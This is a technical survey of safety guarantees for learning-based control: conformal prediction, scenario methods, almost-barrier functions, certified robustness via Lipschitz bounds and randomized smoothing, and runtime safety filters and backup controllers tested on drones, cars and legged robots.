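Conformal prediction uses a list of past errors to set a limit on the next one. Suppose an engineer has a model that predicts where a drone will be in one second, and measures the model's error on each of 99 test flights. The error on the next flight will be no larger than the 90th smallest of these with a probability of at least 90 per cent, provided that all 100 errors come from the same source. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90/100.

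With n past errors and an allowed miss rate α, the limit is the r-th smallest error, where r is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. This holds regardless of how the model works or how its errors are distributed. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026) notes that the method needs at least (1 − α)/α samples. That is 99 samples for a miss rate of 1 per cent and almost a million for a miss rate of one in a million.

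The probability covers the 99 test flights and the new flight together. For a particular set of 99 measured errors, the true share of future errors below the limit may be higher or lower than 90 per cent, typically by about 3 percentage points.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) surveys how engineers use the method to design controllers, verify them in advance and monitor them in operation. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, combine it with reachable sets for a plant whose equations nobody knows:

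1. Train a network to predict the next state of the plant.
2. Use it to predict whole runs, and compare these predictions with 1,000 real runs under the same controller.
3. Choose a radius for each step so that, with probability 90 per cent, the whole of a new run stays within these distances of its prediction.
4. Predict runs from 2,000 new starting states, enlarge each predicted state by its radius, and count the runs whose enlarged states avoid the unsafe set.

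A separate limit for each step would not be enough, because a run of 50 steps has 50 chances to exceed a limit. One solution is to divide the 10 per cent among the steps, which leaves 0.2 per cent for each. Another is to apply the rank argument to the largest weighted error in each run. The two methods gave similar results in most of the experiments.

The final bound on the probability of safety is

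(share of safe runs − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ),

where N is the number of new starting states and δ allows for an unlucky sample of them. With N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the result is at most 83 per cent, even if every enlarged run is safe. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, Ma and colleagues obtain useful guarantees for at least 50 steps, while none of the five competing training methods gets past 20. On two drone tasks, some competitors match their guarantees, but only because those drones learn to stay where they are.

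The theorem behind the formula assumes that the 90 per cent probability holds for each starting state separately. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states, so predictions near an obstacle could be much less reliable than stated, and those elsewhere more reliable.

### When the next case is different

The rank argument requires the past cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) notes that this is a weaker condition than independence. Exchangeability still fails if the engineer makes all 99 test flights in summer and the next flight is in a winter storm. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025), which applies conformal ideas to the control of physical processes such as fluid flow, warns of such shifts and lists several adaptations.

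Retraining a controller can itself cause a shift, because the new controller takes the drone to new places, where old errors are weak evidence about new ones. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of feedback in systems that collect their own data. It proves that conformal prediction can in theory handle any shift, but the general version takes far too much computation, and practical versions work only if the form of the shift is known. The robust method from 2023 instead requires a limit on how far the new conditions differ from the old, and needs more data as that limit grows.

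Adaptive conformal inference adjusts its limits during operation, widening them after every miss and narrowing them slightly after every success. In the long run, the share of misses therefore approaches the target even if conditions change. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) combines adaptive, state-dependent limits with control barrier functions. A long-run share is a weak guarantee for a machine that a single crash could destroy. A drone could meet a 10 per cent target over a year even if most of its misses occurred during one storm.

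### The scenario approach

In the scenario approach, the designer draws N random scenarios and chooses the best design that works for all of them. The theory gives an upper bound on the share of new scenarios in which this design fails. The bound depends on how many parameters the designer adjusted, because a design with more parameters can fit the sample more closely without working in new scenarios.

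With one adjustable number, such as the width of a safety margin, 299 scenarios are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of new scenarios fail. Showing the same thing by testing also takes 299 runs, all without a failure. With ten adjustable numbers, the designer needs about 1,570 scenarios. This guarantee holds with a stated confidence for the sample the designer drew, whereas the basic conformal guarantee averages over possible samples.

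The standard theorem applies to convex problems, in which any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Neural networks lack this property because averaging the weights of two good controllers can produce a bad one. Engineers can get around this by training the network first and then using fresh scenarios to set a single number, such as how far to enlarge its predicted reachable sets. Ma and colleagues say that scenario methods for reachable sets are often too cautious and need large samples for high confidence.

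### Almost-barrier functions

Another way to relax a certificate is to prove its condition almost everywhere and report where the proof is missing. *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions* (Qin, Weng and Gao, 2022) allows gaps in the boundary of a barrier function's safe set, as long as they make up no more than a stated fraction of the boundary's area.

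Networks were trained to keep a simulated car on a road, and the region around the boundary was divided into small cells so that each one could be checked.

| Simulated car | Speed | Boundary certified |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model without skidding | 30 m/s | 99.05% |
| Model with sideways slip | 10 m/s | 86.4% |
| TORCS racing simulator | 20 m/s | 91.14% |

These percentages are shares of area, not probabilities. A small gap in the car's boundary does not matter if the car never reaches it, but if the gap corresponds to leaving a sharp bend too fast, most cars that get into trouble may pass through it. As Qin and colleagues acknowledge, an almost-barrier function therefore does not establish safety in the usual sense. It is useful in practice because it locates the gaps. The researchers calculate which states could lead to a gap within the next 50 steps, so that a monitor can alert a human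 driver in time.

The certified part of the boundary also depends on assumptions. Qin and colleagues estimate the car's motion from sampled states and assume that it changes smoothly between them. For the two more realistic cars, the barrier function uses only the car's distance from the centre of the road and its angle to it. The method fills in speed and other variables from the most similar recorded state, so the 91 per cent does not cover every speed at which a car might reach the boundary.

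### Chance and adversaries

What a percentage ranges over differs from method to method.

| Method | What the percentage ranges over | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic barrier function | disturbances during a run, for every starting state in X | known plant and distribution of disturbances |
| Clean test runs, SMC-ES | starting states and disturbances; confidence ranges over possible test samples | test and use draw from the same distribution |
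| Conformal prediction | past sample and new case together | exchangeable cases |
| Scenario approach | new scenarios; confidence ranges over possible samples | same distribution, and usually a convex problem |
| Almost-barrier function | area of the boundary | smooth motion between samples |

These percentages don't limit what an adversary can do, because an adversary can choose cases instead of drawing them from the assumed distribution. The cart controller with the hidden spike fails from about one starting state in 8,000, but an adversary can make it fail every time by placing the cart at x = 0.5005. A tester who draws 1,000 starting states at random from −1 to 1 has an 88 per cent chance of seeing no failures, and would then correctly report a failure rate below 0.3 per cent.

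Choosing the disturbances helps an adversary, but choosing the starting state does not, because a stochastic barrier function holds for every starting state in X. In the example with the 2 per cent bound, three pushes of 0.6 move the cart from 0 to 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.05. Random gusts with a standard deviation of 0.01 would almost never do this, but an opponent with a strong enough fan could do it on every run.

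To protect against an adversary, a certificate must cover every disturbance or input within a bound. Random sampling can still help establish such a certificate if the defender controls the randomness, as in randomized smoothing, where the defender adds noise to a network's inputs.

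## Certified robustness to sensor errors and altered inputs

In most of the examples so far, the controller knows the exact state. Real controllers work from measurements, which can be wrong because the sensor is noisy or because somebody has tampered with it. Suppose the cart's sensor reports x + e instead of x, where the error e can take any value with |e| ≤ ε and can change at every step. The controller then commands −0.7(x + e), and the closed loop becomes

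next state = 1.2x − 0.7(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.7e.

From |x| ≤ 1, the next state can be as large as 0.5 + 0.7ε, when x = 1 and e = −ε. The set |x| ≤ 1 is therefore forward invariant exactly when ε ≤ 5/7 (about 0.71). With an error of −0.8, a cart at x = 1 appears to be at 0.2, so the controller pushes back by only 0.14 and the next state is 1.06. When ε is smaller, the cart gradually approaches the range |x| ≤ 1.4ε, and a constant error of size ε can hold it at the edge of that range.

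Sensor errors also make the hidden spike at x = 0.5005 easier to exploit. An attacker who can shift the measurement by 0.1 can make any cart between about 0.4 and 0.6 appear to be at 0.5005, and its next state then exceeds 1.

### One command and a whole run

Most research on altered inputs concerns image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to a class. A certificate for a classifier guarantees that the class stays the same for every input within distance ε of a given one. A controller's command usually changes a little with every measurement, so the corresponding certificate bounds that change. For the cart, the bound is 0.7ε.

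Such a certificate covers a single instant, and a less sensitive network can make the closed loop worse. If the controller's output weights are 0.25 instead of 0.7, an error changes the command by at most 0.25ε, but the closed loop becomes 0.95x − 0.25e. The set |x| ≤ 1 is then invariant only for ε ≤ 0.2, and a constant error can push the cart to a distance five times the error. A network that always commands zero is perfectly robust by the classifier's standard, but it lets the cart run away.

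In 2019, network verifiers were still mainly tools for classifiers. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, combined them with control theory to cover errors that an adversary chooses at every step, without a time limit. To their knowledge, they were the first to do so. Their method looks for a limit on the measurements and a limit on the commands that meet two conditions:

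1. If the measurement is within its limit, the command is within its limit. A network verifier proves this.
2. If all commands and errors so far have been within their limits, the next measurement is too. This follows from the plant's equations.

By induction, both limits then hold forever. The algorithm starts with limits of zero and enlarges them until they meet both conditions or exceed what the user allows. If the plant is unstable without a controller, as the cart is, the algorithm first separates out a linear part of the controller that stabilizes the plant, then bounds only the remainder.

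Wang and colleagues tested the method on a pole balanced on a cart, with errors in the measured angle of the pole. A standard method from control theory, which uses only a bound on the network's steepness, could certify errors of up to 0.014 degrees. With the pole allowed to deviate by up to 0.7 degrees, the new method could certify errors 5.3 times as large, or about 0.07 degrees. The comparison favoured the standard method because Wang and colleagues estimated the steepness from samples, which can only underestimate it. The result applies to a linearized model of the cart and pole, and it proves that the angle stays bounded, not that it converges.

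In the same experiment, errors chosen by an adversary moved the pole much farther than random ones. Over a million simulated steps, random errors of up to 0.07 degrees moved it by at most 0.073 degrees. Errors timed to match the closed loop's natural oscillation, like pushes on a swing, moved it by 0.44 degrees within 2,500 steps.

Later work certifies other properties of a whole run. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, by Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, presents CAROL, a training method that computes a lower bound on the total reward when an adversary alters the observed states. In a small example with two steps, the average reward is 6 without errors and provably at least 4 if each observation can be off by 0.5. Because the bound applies to reward, it does not prove that a robot never falls. CAROL also learns its model of the plant from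 data, so the guarantee holds only with a certain probability. The guarantee weakens as runs get longer, because the model can be wrong at any step.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant L bounds a function's steepness. If the input moves by a distance d, the output moves by at most L·d. The cart's controller has L = 0.7. With the spike, the command rises by 1 over a distance of 0.0005, so L is about 2,000.

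A verifier can bound L by multiplying the constants of the network's layers. This bound is valid but often loose. A ReLU has a constant of 1, and adding a fixed number to a neuron doesn't change the constant. A weight matrix's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In the cart's controller, the first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long, and the output layer has a constant of 0.7√2. The product is 1.4, twice the true value, because one of the two ReLUs always outputs zero. A proof that uses L = 1.4 shows that |x| ≤ 1 is invariant only for ε ≤ 5/14, half the true limit.

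*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a known Lipschitz constant gives a certificate for a classifier with almost no extra computation. A classifier computes a score for each class and chooses the one with the highest. Let M be the margin between the two highest scores.

1. If the input moves by a distance d, the list of scores moves by at most L·d.
2. The difference between two scores then changes by at most √2·L·d. The worst case is that one falls and the other rises by the same amount.
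3. The second class can overtake the first only when their difference has shrunk by M.

The class therefore cannot change within the certified radius

r = M / (√2·L).

Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is 0.35. The calculation needs only one run of the network.

A large margin alone is weak evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one photograph. The standard network's margin of 10.2 disappears within a distance of about 0.07, while a network built to have L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24. Finding the exact value of L for a trained network is NP-hard, according to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025). Designers therefore usually choose weight matrices that rotate or reflect vectors without stretching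 them, which keeps L at or below 1 (apart from rounding errors), and train the network for wide margins. This does not work for the attention layers of transformers, because they have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer. It replaces a single run of the network with a vote:

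1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on each copy and count how often it chooses each class.
3. Output the class with the most votes.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The certified radius is

r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

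where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 90 per cent and p_B = 10 per cent, the radius is 0.64.

The formula is itself a Lipschitz bound. When the input moves slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies largely overlaps the old one. For any network, moving the input by d changes Φ⁻¹(p) by at most d/σ for each class. The gap between the two classes' values therefore shrinks by at most 2d/σ, so the classes cannot tie before d reaches r.

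Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, so the certificate uses confidence limits from the vote. If all 1,000 copies get the same class, p_A is at least 99.3 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, and for σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.23. If all 100,000 copies agree, the radius rises only to about 1.91. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the picture harder to classify.

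The certificate applies to the voting procedure, so a machine must run the whole vote for every decision. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, say this takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image. At 10,000 runs per decision, a controller issuing 50 commands per second would need half a million runs per second. Hu and colleagues also say that smoothing methods typically keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1 per cent, which they still consider too high for security-critical uses. At 50 decisions per second, a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean a false certificate every 20 seconds on average.

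### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change up to a stated radius alters the predicted class. The table shows results for LipNeXt, a family of networks with L = 1. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Image set | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
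| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.14 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.42 | 63.6% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt has the best results in a comparison of Lipschitz networks by Hu and colleagues, who do not compare the networks' accuracy with that of randomized smoothing. The strongest network from 2025 in the comparison, BRONet, reached a certified accuracy of 78.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 40.7 per cent on ImageNet, both at a radius of 0.14. The improvement since then required much larger networks, and on ImageNet LipNeXt has two billion parameters while BRONet has 86 million. More training data also helps, but the gains are small relative to the data added. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10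 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 per cent to certified accuracy.

Robustness also reduces ordinary accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained one network on ImageNet for each radius, and the one trained for the larger radius is 16 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

All of these radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if all of them change equally, a radius of 0.14 allows each to change by only about two-thirds of a brightness step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For an image with 150,000 values, a radius of 1 allows about the same change per value.

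### Fog, glare and new viewpoints

Ordinary changes in the weather or the camera's position are much larger than this. Thin fog that brightens every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 10 steps moves it by a distance of about 2.2, five times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table. Glare can turn a whole patch white. If the camera turns slightly, every edge shifts and many pixels change completely, though the scene is the same.

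A larger radius would not solve the problem, because Euclidean distance does not measure how much a picture's meaning has changed. Changing a 4-by-4-pixel patch by 80 steps also moves the picture by 2.2, which could be enough to erase a distant pedestrian. A classifier with a certified radius above 2.2 would have to give the same answer with and without the pedestrian. A verifier could instead use a formula for fog with an adjustable density and cover every density up to a limit. The proof would then hold only for real fog that behaves like the formula.

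### Controllers that use a camera

One way to certify a controller with camera input is to treat the camera and the vision network as one sensor that reports the state with an error, and to assume a bound on that error. The safety proof then leaves out the pixels and resembles the analysis of the cart with |e| ≤ ε.

A single ε for all states is often unnecessarily strict. The cart's next state stays within ±1 as long as |e| ≤ (1 − 0.5|x|)/0.7, which allows an error of 1.43 at the centre but only 0.71 at the edge. Errors of vision systems also vary with the state, and may be strongly biased in some places. Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, therefore estimate the error separately for each perceived state:

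1. Collect pairs of true and perceived states.
2. Fit a statistical model (a Gaussian process) that gives, for each perceived state, a region that contains the true state with a probability of 95 per cent.
3. Train a controller and a barrier function together, so that the barrier condition holds for every state in that region.
4. Where the condition fails because the region is too large, collect more pairs and repeat.

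If the vision system reports the same perceived state for very different true states, more data will not help. The algorithm then returns the perceived states where it failed, so engineers can improve the vision system.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a simple vehicle, a pole on a cart, and a car in the CARLA driving simulator that keeps its lane using a front camera and a lane-detection network. The test runs started in states from which the machine would leave the safe set within one second without control. Controllers that treated the perceived state as exact left the safe set in 58, 85 and 61 per cent of ten-second runs. With the error model, the method found controllers that preserved safety on all three tasks.

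The result has two gaps as a certificate. The theorem requires the region to contain the true state every time, but the 95 per cent probability applies to each state separately, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for whole runs needs further theory. They also trained the barrier condition on sampled states and did not verify it between those states. The error model describes only the conditions in which the pairs were collected.

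### Does certified robustness make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. The certified radius is a distance within which altering an input does not change the class the network assigns, whether or not that class is correct. Researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, an input altered to make the network give a wrong answer. In an experiment the researchers know the correct class, but the operator of a deployed system does not. If an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign until the network classifies it as a speed-limit sign, and then alters it a little further, the altered picture has its own certified radius for the wrong class.

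Clean and attacked inputs can both have certificates, so a certificate does not show whether an attack has taken place. Cullen and colleagues call this problem "detection without distinction". As an extreme case, they describe a classifier that gives every input the same class with 75 per cent probability. It would certify every input, although its answers contain no information.

Cullen and colleagues also object that an attacker can use a certificate to learn where not to search, so they recommend showing it only to trusted users. An attacker may also rotate the picture, or make changes that are small by another measure of distance but exceed the certified distance. Finally, operators who believe they have a guarantee may neglect other protections, which would make certification "security theater". This objection is plausible, but Cullen and colleagues do not measure how operators behave.

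The best reply to the first objection is that distance is symmetric. If a received picture has a certified radius of 0.3, every picture within 0.3 of it has the same class, including the original if the attacker moved it by no more than 0.3. The misclassified stop sign must therefore lie further from the original than its own certified radius. A system that rejects every input with a certified radius below 0.3 never accepts an input whose class was changed by an attack of up to 0.3. Some Lipschitz networks that Brau and colleagues describe do this by assigning inputs they cannot certify to an extra class. Cullen and colleagues themselves accept that the class stays constant if the attacker respects the bound, and they regard a *missing* certificate as reliable information.

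A certified classifier can still give wrong answers on unaltered pictures. Brau and colleagues state that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, and that no current method comes close to certifying that it is correct. Certified accuracy partly addresses this problem, because it counts only correct answers. A certified accuracy of 68.6 per cent at a radius of 0.28 means that for roughly 69 of 100 similar pictures, no attack of that size can cause an error, but the operator cannot tell which pictures these are. Other researchers try to certify the detection of attacked inputs, as in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

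Cullen and colleagues accept the reply that partial protection is better than none. They object mainly to presenting it as a general guarantee. That is a fair criticism of how people describe certificates, but it does not show that the theorems are wrong.

A certificate for a closed loop avoids the first objection because its specification refers to the true state. If ε ≤ 5/7, the cart stays within |x| ≤ 1 whether the errors come from noise or an attacker, and whether or not anyone notices them. But an attacker with full control of the sensor can introduce larger errors. If the attacker reports x = 0 at every step, the command stays at zero and the cart's distance from its mark grows by a fifth with each step.

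## Safety filters around an unproved network

Some robots now run networks far too large for any verifier. Engineers can leave such a network unproved and place a safety filter between it and the plant. The filter is a much smaller component that checks every command and overrides those that would break a safety condition. The proof then covers only the filter and the plant. Because it must hold for any command the network might give, it stays valid however large the network is and however badly it was trained.

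### The closest safe command

A barrier-function filter enforces the barrier condition at run time, so that h, which is positive inside the safe set, never falls faster than αh. When the network gives a command u_net, the filter looks for the command u that

minimises |u − u_net|² subject to ∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x),

with u inside the actuators' limits. A network command that already meets these conditions passes unchanged. If commands enter the plant's equations linearly, this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard solvers handle very quickly.

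Suppose the controller sets a machine's speed directly, so that ẋ = u, and there is a wall at x = 1. Take h = 1 − x and α = 2. Since h changes at the rate −u, the condition becomes −u ≥ −2(1 − x), or

u ≤ 2(1 − x).

At x = 0.9, the limit is 0.2. If the network commands 1, the filter sends 0.2 instead. Commands of 0.1 or −3 pass unchanged.

If the network always commands 1, starting from x = 0, the filter does nothing until x = 0.5, where the limit has fallen to 1. After that, the remaining distance shrinks as 0.5e^(−2t). It is about 0.07 after one second and 0.009 after two, and it never reaches zero. A larger α allows a faster approach. With α = 10, the machine could still move at full speed at x = 0.9.

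A drone's command directly changes its acceleration, not its speed, so the rate of change of its distance from a tree does not depend on the current command. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts a lower limit on a weighted sum of the barrier function and its first and second derivatives, because the second derivative depends on the acceleration and so on the command.

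### Keeping an escape open

Finding a barrier function that respects the actuators' limits can be difficult. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare filters that start instead from a known escape manoeuvre, such as full braking, and a set of states where the machine can safely remain, such as standing still. The simplest predictive filter of this kind repeats four steps:

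1. Calculate where the network's command would take the machine by the next update.
2. Calculate the escape manoeuvre from there.
3. Accept the command if the whole path is safe and ends in the set of safe resting states.
4. Otherwise, carry out the escape manoeuvre.

If the machine starts with a safe escape, it always has one, because the filter accepts only commands that preserve an escape.

The car from the earlier example, which can brake at 5 m/s², is now travelling at 10 m/s, 12 metres from a wall. The filter updates every 0.1 seconds. If the network commands an acceleration of 5 m/s², the car will be 10.975 metres from the wall at the next update and will need 11.025 metres to stop. That is 5 centimetres too far, so the filter rejects the command. If the network holds the speed constant, the car will have 11 metres left and need 10, so the filter accepts the command.

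*A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes another version, which plans a sequence of safe commands with as little correction as possible, applies the first and then plans again.

Such filters can be too cautious. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, a robot must cross a hallway that a faster obstacle sweeps repeatedly. The only refuge is a side pocket. The filter with the four steps above sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, and the robot never reached its goal. A barrier filter built from the same escape manoeuvre also failed to get it there. A third filter, gatekeeper, also evaluates plans that follow the original controller for several seconds before escaping. The robot reached its goal with gatekeeper, which passed the original controller's commands unchanged in 87.5 per cent of steps,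 compared with 55.3 and 28.8 per cent for the other two filters.

The acceptance rule also affects how often a filter uses the network's proposals. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) describes a filter that keeps the last safe plan unless the network proposes another safe plan that improves the control objective by enough. The learned policies broke constraints in 0.6 to 7 per cent of episodes without the filter and in none with it. However, a strict test of improvement accepted only 4.4 per cent of the proposals for a robot arm. A more tolerant test raised this to 97.1 per cent and preserved the proof of convergence.

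### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, requires engineers to do more of the work in advance. They build a simple backup controller and determine its recovery region, the set of states from which it can always keep the machine safe. A sublevel set of a Lyapunov function can serve as this region if it contains no unsafe states. The network controls the machine while the state is well inside the region, and a decision module switches to the backup before the state can leave. The module must switch early enough that even the network's worst command cannot take the machine out of the region before the next check.

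*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777's main controller is complex, and a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the 747's flight envelope.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup does not need to do the network's job. A backup for a delivery drone might only hover or land. Designers also have to decide when the network gets control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the network regains control once the system is safe and stable again.

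### Requiring evidence from the main controller

The filters described so far need to know where the obstacles are. In a self-driving car, this information comes from perception software, which often contains large networks too. Jackson and colleagues consider perception a weaker link than control, and they argue that a separate monitor with simple perception would not solve the problem. A lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) picks up reflections from snowflakes. A monitor that brakes for a few close reflections will stop for snow, and one that ignores them may miss a motorcycle. A monitor that can tell the two apart is probably too complex to verify.

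Their alternative is to make the main controller supply evidence that each action is safe. They call this evidence a certificate, although it concerns a single moment and is not a proof about the closed loop. It contains the proposed action and a selection of sensor readings, which the sensor has signed so that the controller cannot alter them. To justify driving straight ahead, the controller discards the reflections it attributes to snow and submits the rest. The monitor then checks that

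- every point is at least the car's stopping distance away,
- the points extend across the full width and height of the lane ahead,
- the gaps between neighbouring points are below a fixed limit.

Each reflection proves that the line of sight to that point is clear. Any obstacle both wider and taller than the gaps must therefore be beyond the stopping distance. If the controller misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and discards the branch's reflections, the pattern has a hole and the monitor rejects the action.

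The monitor has 32 lines of code, while the controller and its libraries have 2,162. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an SMT solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points. They also demonstrated the system on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches, but did not measure a failure rate. The monitor accepted a clear path through the confetti and rejected the path when the controller had discarded the cables.

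The guarantee holds only if the sensor and brakes work. Even then, a tall, thin pole can fit between the points, and a harmless paper bag blocks as many of them as a rock. A fault in the controller can also stop the car on an empty road, because the monitor intervenes whenever valid evidence is missing. The design does not suit a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, because such a network provides no argument for the monitor to check.

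### What the guarantee depends on

In the wall example, the proof assumes that the machine moves at exactly the commanded speed. If wind adds 0.3 towards the wall, the filter's limit cancels the wind only at x = 1.15, beyond the wall. *LBA-CBF* (2026) reduces this dependence on a fixed model by estimating outside forces during flight. On a small quadrotor with a conventional controller, its filter compared recent motion with the predictions for 250,000 combinations of horizontal forces and kept the drone safe while a payload swung beneath it.

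The filter also needs an accurate state estimate or a safety margin at least as large as the sensor error. Without that margin, a sensor that always reads 0.1 too low would let the machine approach x = 1.1.

A filter can only work if a safe command exists within the actuators' limits. In the wall example, stopping is always possible, but no filter can prevent a crash if the car is already too close to the wall to stop. Some filters relax the safety condition when they find no feasible command. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the share of steps in which this happens. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a conventional predictive filter stopped working at a high noise level because its solver found no solution.

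A digital filter holds each command until the next update, so the update interval affects safety. If the filter in the wall example updates every 0.6 seconds, a machine at 0.9 moving at the permitted speed of 0.2 reaches 1.02, past the wall, before the next update. With exact measurements and no delay, any interval up to 0.5 seconds is safe.

The filter itself needs a proof. The filters in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) are neural approximations that greatly reduced violations in training but have no formal guarantee.

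### Results on real robots and drones

Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues (2026), in *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture*, tested a barrier condition on walking robots that follow written instructions. A vision-language model, a large network that processes images and text, proposes short moves. A planner searches for a motion in which the clearance from every obstacle shrinks by at most 5 per cent in each 0.05-second step. At a clearance of 1 metre, this allows an approach speed of about 1 metre per second. If the planner finds no such motion, the robot stops.

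*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) uses a shield, a filter that replaces unsafe actions, and divides the controller into two networks. The large one interprets images and instructions and sends a short list of numbers to the small one, which also receives distance readings and chooses the action. The small network has only two layers of 32 neurons, so a verifier can identify regions of its inputs where it never chooses an unsafe action, whatever the large network sends. The shield has to act only outside these regions, which cover 77.1 per cent of the input space for the real robot. The guarantee is statistical, with a target of at most 0.5 per cent of the certified volume being wrongly certified, at 97.6 per cent confidence.

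| Machine | Runs | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Task success without / with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, 6 m arena (Kulkarni and colleagues) | 75 each way | 33% on simple tasks, 50% on complex ones | none | 75% / 75% |
| Humanoid, 12 m arena (same source) | 60 each way | 100% | none | not reported |
| Four-legged robot, simple tasks (same source) | not stated | 67% | 20% | 47% / 73% |
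| Four-legged robot, complex tasks (same source) | not stated | 91% | 8% | 46% / 54% |
| Wheeled robot indoors (Corsi and colleagues) | 18 | 27.8% | none | 61.1% / 61.1% |
| Quadrotor among obstacles (Zhang and colleagues) | 120, all with filter | not tested | 4 failed flights | – / 97% |

The 6-metre arena test is better evidence for the barrier condition because the humanoid used the same planner with and without it. In the 12-metre arena, Kulkarni and colleagues switched off the planner along with the barrier condition. Collisions disappeared in these tests but the success rate stayed the same, because a run could count as a success despite a collision.

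The samples are small. By the formula for clean test runs, 60 runs without a collision show with 95 per cent confidence only that the collision rate is below 4.9 per cent, and 18 runs show only that it is below about 15 per cent. The four-legged robot did hit things while the filter was on, mostly thin wires, narrow poles, table edges and objects in its lidar's blind spots. None of these were on the map the filter used to calculate clearances.

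All four failed quadrotor flights took place in the two most cluttered layouts, one at 5 metres per second and three at 7. Zhang and colleagues compared flights with and without the filter only in simulation. The filter raised the success rate from 94 to 100 per cent at 5 metres per second and from 37 to 48 per cent at 9, the highest speed. It changed the command in 13 per cent of steps in the more complex simulations. One possible reason for the remaining failures at 9 metres per second is that the optimisation sets no limit on acceleration, so the filter may command more than the motors can deliver.

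Corsi and colleagues' shield was active in 7.8 per cent of steps on the real robot, with no loss of success. In simulation, the same method replaced only 1.13 per cent of the actions of a controller built on a pretrained vision-language-action model, but reduced its success rate from 80.1 to 68.2 per cent. A filter can therefore lower the success rate considerably even if it rarely intervenes.

### Why the size of the network does not matter

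A filter needs only the network's output, so its computing time does not depend on the network's number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues' filter took 0.09 milliseconds on average and at most 0.39. Kulkarni and colleagues used the same planner and barrier condition with versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and with NaVILA, a model for legged robots. The command can also come from a person. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a learned filter on a real car changed a human driver's steering by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees) to keep the car on an oval track.

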